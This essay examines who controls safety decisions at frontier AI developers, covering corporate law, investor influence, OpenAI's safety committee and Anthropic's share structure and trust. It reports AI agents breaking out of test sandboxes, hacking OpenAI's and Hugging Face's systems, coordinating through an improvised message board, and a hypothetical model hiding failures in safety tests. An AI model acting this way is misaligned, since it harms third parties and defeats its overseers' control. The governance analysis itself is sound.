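# Should accountable individuals, rather than investors, control safety decisions at frontier AI developers?

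## What is an accountable individual, and which decisions are safety-critical?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They regularly decide whether to train a stronger model, what tools to give it and who may use it. Some of these choices can cause or prevent severe harm, and the people who make them work for businesses whose investors expect a return. In medicine, law, engineering, nuclear power and banking, only people who hold a licence or answer personally for the result may make certain decisions. Whether frontier developers should follow a similar rule is now a practical question, because their own leaders and staff have begun to say publicly that the technology is moving too fast to keep safe.

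An accountable individual is a named person who has the authority to make a decision and faces personal consequences for making it badly. Ordinary company law allows a developer to put such a person in charge of safety but does not require it.

### How a company divides power

Shareholders have a claim on a company's profits and usually a vote. They do not run the business, although the law textbook at Open Casebook notes that many people assume they do. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives that task to a board of directors, who must be human beings but need not own shares. The board acts by majority vote. According to the State of Delaware's plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*, the board's work includes setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing senior executives, and only some major transactions also need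 shareholders' consent. The chief executive runs the company day to day and delegates most decisions to managers and staff.

The chief executive, or a delegate, would normally decide whether to release a new model. The board can take the decision back or pass it to a committee of directors. The Delaware Code also lets a company's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, transfer board powers to another person.

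Dismissal follows the same chain. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, the board can remove the chief executive, and the chief executive can dismiss nearly everyone else. The statute has exceptions for directors, and a founder who wants a board that investors cannot remove would start with them. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove them, unless the certificate says otherwise. If one class of shares elects its own directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

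### How investors influence decisions they do not take

Investors in frontier developers have often accepted few or no votes. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, gives the clearest account of what they obtained instead. It draws on internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, and press reports described both holdings as non-voting. Yet at least one partnership gave the investor advance notice of important decisions, and at least one gave the investor's executives a right to consult with the developer. Microsoft could attend OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer until it gave up the seat in 2024. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more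 than three years.

At least one contract also barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud. The developers had also promised to spend much of the money they received on the investors' computing services, so their investors were also their most important suppliers. These terms don't give investors the power to order a release, and the FTC staff noted that partners had used their rights to varying degrees. The staff's information ends in September 2024, and some terms have since changed.

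An investor that does not control a company can still make its funding depend on a decision that belongs to others. In spring 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to put up to $30 billion into OpenAI, with an option to cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October. Fortune (2025) described the result as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects), controlled by a nonprofit foundation and 27 per cent owned by Microsoft. SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, and then owned about 11 per cent. The condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, not any of its models.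 OpenAI also had its own reasons to restructure, since the old form limited how it could raise capital, and outsiders cannot tell how much the $10 billion influenced its decision.

Once a company lists on a stock exchange, its share price can exert some of the same pressure. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and finished the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The next day the shares fell 9.1 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic slides 9.1% to shrink IPO gain as AI trade unravels*. Traders blamed a wider sell-off and disappointed fund managers, and no safety decision was involved. But if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a model back, he can now see how shareholders react within hours. The company also has to fund some $900 billion of commitments for computing power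 and data centres, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Amodei told an interviewer that the pull between safety and progress was one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

Staff are also investors. Anthropic's listing let some current and former employees immediately sell about 300 million shares, worth around $26 billion at the offer price, and the Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic's turbulent trading debut* gave 15 December as the date for about 300 million more. An engineer who thinks a launch should wait may own shares whose value depends on it. It is hard to say how much that affects anyone's judgement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, and researchers and employees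 said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Equity has evidently not kept everyone quiet, although these people spoke anonymously.

### The decisions in a model's life

Public argument about dangerous models tends to fix on release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI, object that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones can make it inevitable. The main safety-critical decisions, in the order in which they usually first arise, are these:

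| Decision | What the developer settles | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Whether to build a more capable model, and behind what security | It can stop the run and delete the model; it cannot recover a stolen copy |
| Internal use | Whether staff may work with the model before outsiders do | It can end access; code and research that the model helped to produce remain in use |
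| Tools and network access | What an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) may run, open or reach | It can cut the connection; it may be unable to repair what the agent did to other people's systems |
| Outside testing | Who else examines the model, where, and with which safeguards | It can end access; it cannot take back what has leaked |
| Release | Who may use the model, and whether they get a service or a copy | It can switch off a service; it cannot recall published weights, the numbers that make up the model |
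| Withdrawal | Whether to take a released model away from users | Nearly everything, since it can restore the service |
| Incident reporting | Whom to tell about a failure, and how soon | It can correct a report; it cannot recover the time that a late one lost |

The decisions in the first rows deserve more attention than they get. Mills reports that some people at the companies want to stop releasing the strongest models and keep them for internal use. That would settle the decision about release but leave most of the others open. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and mentioned that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Internal use also has wider effects than it seems to, because current models help to build their successors.

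Events in 2026 support what the spokesperson said. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Deciding that an odd event is minor can therefore be safety-critical too, though that decision may never reach an executive. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of real organisations. The models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment, so outside testing, which is meant to reduce risk, had also created it.

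Developers' written safety policies sometimes take effect too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, criticizes one that halts development only when a model passes a "Critical" threshold of capability, because the model may already be dangerous before anyone detects that it has passed. The power to stop an irreversible decision is useful only before the decision is carried out. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an independent supervisor halt training runs above a stated amount of computing, releases above a stated level of capability, and the operation of agents outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). Their list omits purely internal use of a finished model, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2026.

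A decision may also be easy to reverse technically but very hard to reverse commercially. A developer can switch off a hosted model quickly. But The Business Times reported that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year by the end of September 2026, and many of them will have built products on the model it would be switching off.

### Authority, consequence and protection

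Suppose a developer has promised to launch a model on Monday. On Saturday, a test engineer finds that the model sometimes hides its failures in safety tests.

The chief executive decides whether to launch a model but faces little personal consequence if it then helps someone cause a disaster. The company will pay any damages a court awards, and she may lose her job but will probably keep her fortune. Directors can be in a similar position. According to the State of Delaware, its law allows a company's charter to free them from personal damages for lack of care, though not for disloyalty.

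The head of safety is in a worse position, because she faces consequences for a decision she could not make. She signed the safety report, and regulators and reporters will ask her why the model was released, but the chief executive is allowed to launch it over her objection. The test engineer is protected by a rule that forbids the company to punish anyone for raising a concern. His job is safe, but he cannot delay the launch and will never have to answer for it. The operator of the release system could refuse to start it, but the company would dismiss him that day and find someone else to do it.

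Everyone in this company has done their job, and the model has still been released. The obvious fix is to give the head of safety stop authority, which is the power to halt the launch rather than only to advise, warn or audit. But if the chief executive can dismiss her on Sunday, she has that authority for only one day. She also needs a protected refusal, meaning that the company cannot lawfully dismiss or penalise her for halting the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it.

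Protection alone would let the head of safety block or approve every launch without facing any consequence. The definition of an accountable individual therefore includes a consequence, and for the same reason Rosenbacke and colleagues include accountability for failing to intervene in their definition of control. They distinguish accountability from answerability, the duty to explain a decision afterwards. If the explanation can change nothing, they write, "the name is decoration". But a penalty for every bad outcome would lead her to refuse every launch, like the surgeon in their paper who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sick. They would have reviewers ask instead whether the person deciding disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. Reviewers can judge this even when experts disagree about how dangerous the model was.

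### Four families of rule

Legislators, professions and companies have combined authority, consequence and protection in four main ways:

- Ownership restrictions allow only members of a profession to own or control a firm that practises it, as most American states do for law firms, so that no outside investor can give the practitioner orders.
- Rules that reserve decisions for licensed professionals leave ownership open but forbid certain acts without the approval of someone whom the state or a professional body can bar from practice, such as the engineer who seals the plans of a bridge.
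- Personal accountability of approved managers, the British approach to banks, puts a named senior manager in charge of each important area and lets the regulator penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps to run it properly.
- Boards insulated from investors keep the decision inside the company but give the choice of some or all directors to a body with no claim on the profits, or with a public purpose that comes first, such as a trust or a nonprofit foundation.

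## Who can stop a model at OpenAI?

On paper, people whom investors do not choose have the final say on a dangerous OpenAI model. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models, and a committee of the Foundation's board has the authority to halt a release. The committee's chair has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. But the worst failures of 2026 began in internal tests, and critics who reviewed the public record could not tell whether the committee had any part in the decisions behind them.

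### The chain of authority

| Who | What they may do about a model | Who can overrule or replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Test it and report what they find | Their managers |
| Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel | Judge how dangerous it is and whether its safeguards suffice | The company's leadership |
| Chief executive, Sam Altman | Pause its training, withhold it or release it | The company's board and, on safety, the committee |
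| Board of OpenAI Group PBC | Reverse the chief executive's decision or dismiss him | The Foundation's board, which appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation's board, which can change the committee's powers after notifying California's attorney general |
| Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Choose the company's directors | A court, if an attorney general sues |

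The lower half of this chain comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on when a model is safe to release. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership may accept or reject. Altman can therefore launch a model over the group's objection unless the company's board or the committee steps in. OpenAI wrote that version before its restructuring, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, pointed out in September that the policy still omitted the committee's power to stop a release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the group "may" review the company's determinations and the committee may oversee them, which does not commit either body to doing so.

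OpenAI also has a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. Breaching it can bring penalties under California law. However, as Not For Private Gain observed, it largely excludes models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it omits the older policy's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. That commitment, OpenAI's strongest promise to stop, therefore remains in the older policy, which carries weaker legal consequences.

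Staff near the bottom of the chain can know a great deal but have little power to decide. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches before he resigned in autumn 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, his letter in The Atlantic described "perpetual sprints" and a habit of releasing systems first and fixing problems afterwards, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted developers to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. The summary mentions no launch that he tried and failed to stop, so his complaint is evidence more about the pace of work than about anyone overruling him.

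### November 2023

The nonprofit's board once used a greater power than any the committee has. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Investors had no vote. Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and other investors lobbied for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

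The directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. Employees who left could have rebuilt much of OpenAI's research inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority. Any body that uses formal power over a frontier developer has to account for this risk, because the people who know how to build the models can take that knowledge elsewhere.

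The episode is weaker evidence about a veto over a single model. The directors gave the staff very little explanation, and WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal. Employees also give up less when a single model is held back. They miss a launch date and perhaps lose some of the value of their shares, but they don't have to choose between their chief executive and their board. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traced OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's removal and return.

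### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets in that state. OpenAI changed its plan, and after a review of more than a year, both officials agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

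The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October allows the Safety and Security Committee to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must decide by the mission alone and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced matching commitments on 28 October.

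OpenAI's charter exempts safety decisions from the balancing of competing interests that a public benefit corporation's directors ordinarily do. Read literally, it forbids a director from voting for a risky release on the grounds that the company needs the revenue.

A director can still favour a fast release for other reasons. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the company has argued that wide access helps achieve this. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who sincerely believes this could approve a launch that also pleases investors, and a court would struggle to establish which reason led to the decision.

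It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends beyond releases. The memorandum gives it the power to halt "the release of models". A broader clause entitles the committee to oversee safety practices in both development and deployment, and requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. That right might cover a training run or a dangerous test, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that "safety and security issues" include everything the committee's members decide in that role. On that reading, the committee can bring a matter under the mission-only rule by taking it up, but someone first has to tell the committee about it.

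A committee member is better protected than the head of safety in the earlier example, because members are not employees and Altman cannot dismiss them on his own. But the memorandum does not protect their seats from the rest of the Foundation's board, which includes Altman. Members have the ordinary duties of a nonprofit's director, and the memorandum adds no personal penalty for letting a dangerous model through.

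### How the committee has used its power

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 as an advisory body to the full board, with Altman as one of its four original members (OpenAI, 2024). He left later that year, and in September 2024 the board passed the resolution that sets out the committee's present authority. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee and was for some time the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. He may attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and must receive whatever its directors receive.

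In November 2025 Kolter told an interviewer that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Fortune (2025) reported that he would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release. He answered under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a business. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its demands for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback.

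This is the best public evidence that the committee can stop something. It partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the company went along with the committee each time, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen in a dispute. Nobody has yet seen the committee hold back a model that Altman was determined to launch. Kolter also did not reveal how long the delays lasted or what they cost. He spoke of requests, although the memorandum allows the committee to give orders. The difference may matter little in practice, because a chief executive who expects an order will usually comply with a request.

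The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum does entitle the Foundation to the company's staff and technology free of charge. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to play down the committee, but that is an odd way to describe the body that can overrule the company on safety.

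### The Hugging Face breach

Most of the decisions behind the breach of July 2026 were not about releasing a model. By 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were using an improvised message board inside its systems, an early sign that staff misread that month. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The following weekend, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, took internal credentials and copied private code. About a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

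The reconstruction identifies the responders only by role and does not name anyone who accepted their advice or approved the restart. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's only documented role in the affair came after the damage, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

A veto over releases could not have helped on 27 June, because nobody was proposing a release. Someone on duty needed the authority to stop the test, and a reason to be more afraid of letting it run than of interrupting it. The responders evidently could recommend a stop. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning, which the responders might have expected to warn them, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

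### The pauses and the two Astra models

OpenAI stopped work several times afterwards. In August it paused some training and testing as its next model, GPT-6 Astra, approached the Preparedness Framework's critical level of hacking ability. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and slower training, and restarted its largest training run ten days later. In September an agent got round a block on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

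Not For Private Gain and Asianet Newsable attribute these pauses to OpenAI as a whole. Someone there can clearly halt training at short notice, but it is unclear whether Altman chose to pause or the committee required it. This matters because Altman can end a pause he ordered himself, even on the day a competitor launches something better, but would presumably need the committee's consent to end one it had ordered.

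Similar uncertainty surrounds the release of Astra. On 1 September OpenAI designated it the company's first model with critical hacking ability, and two days later began offering it to selected customers. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for a critical model, because OpenAI had intended to write them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising. OpenAI had at least announced restrictions on testing, network access and monitoring, along with a plan to update the policy. But someone still had to judge those measures good enough without a written standard. Under the framework, that judgement would start with the Safety Advisory Group and then pass to the company's leadership.

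Press reports place the final decision higher, with the committee. *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) states that the committee has "final authority" over new releases. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says the same, gives Astra as an example, and adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. The memorandum supports this description, since a body that can halt any release has the final say whenever it intervenes. Kolter's testimony also referred to a "final review" by the committee. However, neither article reports that the committee voted on Astra. If the committee raises no objection, the decision stays with the chief executive.

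The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would be the most revealing case if outsiders knew who made the decision. OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but in late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The structure is meant to put safety ahead of a commercial launch, as happened here. If the committee ordered it, this is the strongest evidence yet that the committee works, but if Altman decided alone, it shows only that a chief executive with investors to satisfy will sometimes hold a model back without an order.

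### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center and then advised the US government on testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining it. He keeps his government post but will take no part in its work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

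In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three years. He cautioned that these figures expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He expected that AI systems might soon take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly, before anyone had learned to align them reliably. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results that they could verify.

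The appointment gives the committee a member who can question the company's researchers on their own subject and who has said that developers should slow down when necessary. It also appears to meet, about seven weeks early, the attorneys general's demand for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, although California's text refers to a "current" director and he was not one when OpenAI signed it. If the rest of the committee has not changed since November 2025, three of its five members also sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

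### Lawsuits and a possible listing

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, a little over a year after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

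If California wins, a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, which would cover internal decisions that a veto over releases does not. The remedies described in news reports would apply to the company. In a separate case, the Florida Attorney General sued Altman by name alongside OpenAI in June, alleging that they had ignored warnings and put speed to market ahead of users' safety. That case concerns harm to ChatGPT users and is unrelated to the breach.

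In November, OpenAI began embedded assessments, in which the outside organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessments could give the committee a source of information other than management, if the findings reach it. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a tool introduced on 9 November to track and stop AI workloads. Such a tool makes it quicker to carry out an order to stop, regardless of who gives the order.

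A stock market listing would test how durable the arrangement is. OpenAI was reportedly planning one for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm that the Foundation's control and the committee's rights would survive. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company generally needs the Foundation's written approval before it creates other shares that carry a vote on directors, so it could sell shares to the public without giving buyers a say over its board. The Foundation must also give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. The state could use that time to object or go to court, but the memorandum gives it no veto.

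The Foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to keep them. The committee's approval right depends on a contract between the Foundation and the company. Their boards, which have nearly the same members, could renegotiate it, provided they promptly sent any material amendment to the attorney general.

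## Who can stop a model at Anthropic and the other large developers?

OpenAI's committee has the express power to halt a release. Anthropic has not publicly given that power to any body outside its management. An independent trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and the company's seven founders control most other shareholder votes, but neither power determines what happens to a particular model. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus was unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. The decision therefore depends on a safety policy that Anthropic writes for itself, and in February 2026 the company weakened that policy's promise to pause.

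### Five classes of share

Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq. Its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of share. Public investors can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
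| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders control | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

Classes F and T each consist of a single share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the Class F share's voting weight adjusts so that it always has 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many new Class A shares the company issues. The seven founders also own Class A shares, and Financial Express put each founder's holding at 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the offering. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61 per cent of the vote.

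Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share structure does not affect the influence they have through their supply contracts.

### Who could remove a director, the chief executive or the trust

The trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them without asking the shareholders. The holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, listed Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, and a third director not yet named for those seats. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how it votes. Four founders can therefore decide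 who fills the three seats, but Dario Amodei cannot do so alone.

Public shareholders could decide a vote only if the founders failed to agree. Libnanews reports that the Class F share then generally follows the split among the Class A votes, provided enough founders took part. With seven voters, a tie could occur only if someone abstained or left.

Only the board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The trust cannot do so directly, as NDTV Profit pointed out, but it appoints four of the seven directors and could replace them if they refused to act. Even if dismissed, Amodei might keep considerable power, because the trust has no say over his seat on the board. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", and a disagreement about safety might not count as cause. The directors would also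 have to worry, as OpenAI's did in 2023, that the staff would leave with him.

The trust's four directors could refuse to propose a merger and Founder LLC could vote it down, so a buyer would have to persuade both groups. This makes it harder for a rival or an impatient investor to buy the company and change its policy, which is one route to a reckless release. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that the structure could obstruct an unwanted takeover or an attempt by shareholders to remove directors.

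The power to change or abolish the trust has caused the most argument. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, because the design was experimental and might need repair. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The objection was still being raised in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

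The listing seems to have moved this power to other people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which the company allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock each has pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker likewise found that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors probably can no longer abolish the trust on their own. The founders could do so if enough employees agreed, even though the trust is meant to oversee the company they run. Anthropic's employees would then have a formal vote on the kind of question that OpenAI's employees could influence only by threatening to resign.

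The founders would lose control if fewer than three eligible founders remained for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition, the company would take back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect the minority of directors, and the trust would keep its majority. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control until well after the company thinks AI will have surpassed human abilities, so on his view they will still be in charge when Anthropic makes its most dangerous decisions.

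### The trustees

The trust is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and since then the trustees have elected their successors. They serve one-year terms, and the rules are designed to prevent them from having any financial interest in the company. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five.

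The trustees serve one-year terms, which would leave them exposed if management decided on renewals. They elect one another instead, so a trustee has more to fear from displeasing the other trustees than from displeasing Dario Amodei. But this arrangement can also preserve the preferences of whoever chose the first trustees, and the founders had a part in that choice. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could either protect Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

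Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health, chairs the trust. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz described the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair given these backgrounds. Bernanke knows well how institutions behave in a crisis, but he would have to rely on someone else, most likely an Anthropic employee, to judge whether a new model is hiding its abilities in tests.

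The trustees' financial independence also does not extend to the directors they choose. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Kingston, a business ethicist who follows the trust, quoted Anthropic's announcement that Narasimhan's arrival gave trust-appointed directors a majority. According to Financial Express, he holds 176,050 shares, worth about $15 million at the offer price. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Liddell holds far fewer shares, but he and his wife told the company they were interested in buying up to $3 million worth in the offering. The people who would review a dangerous model for the board therefore gain when its launch goes well, although directors of listed companies usually own shares and these sums may matter little to two wealthy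 men. No published rule lets their committee veto a launch.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because outsiders, through the trust, elect most of the board. This status exempts Anthropic from some rules on independence. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee that handles board nominations, which gives her a larger part in choosing directors.

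### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. The policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company follows it. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and this officer jointly decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before the model went ahead, but neither body had to approve it. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post that month.

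The post comes closer to the role of an accountable individual than anything in OpenAI's published structure, because its holder is a named person with a share in the decision. But the policy sets no personal penalty for approving a model that then does serious harm, and it cannot stop the company from replacing an officer who refuses approval. Kaplan is unusually well protected in practice, because he has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC and a fortune that does not depend on his salary. That protection does not come with the post, so an officer hired from outside would be about as exposed as the head of safety in the earlier example.

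Until 2026, the policy gave the officer a firm rule, a promise that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on its models' risks. It argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

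That argument has some force. A pause by one company does not remove the danger from its competitors' models, and the company may lose influence it could have used on those competitors. But the exception covers most situations in which anyone would want the promise. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's models fell behind OpenAI's in quality during the third quarter of 2026, then regained a clear lead with Claude Opus 5.5. If the lead changes hands within months, it will rarely be large enough to trigger a pause. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is, and the people making that judgement would bear much of the loss if it stopped.

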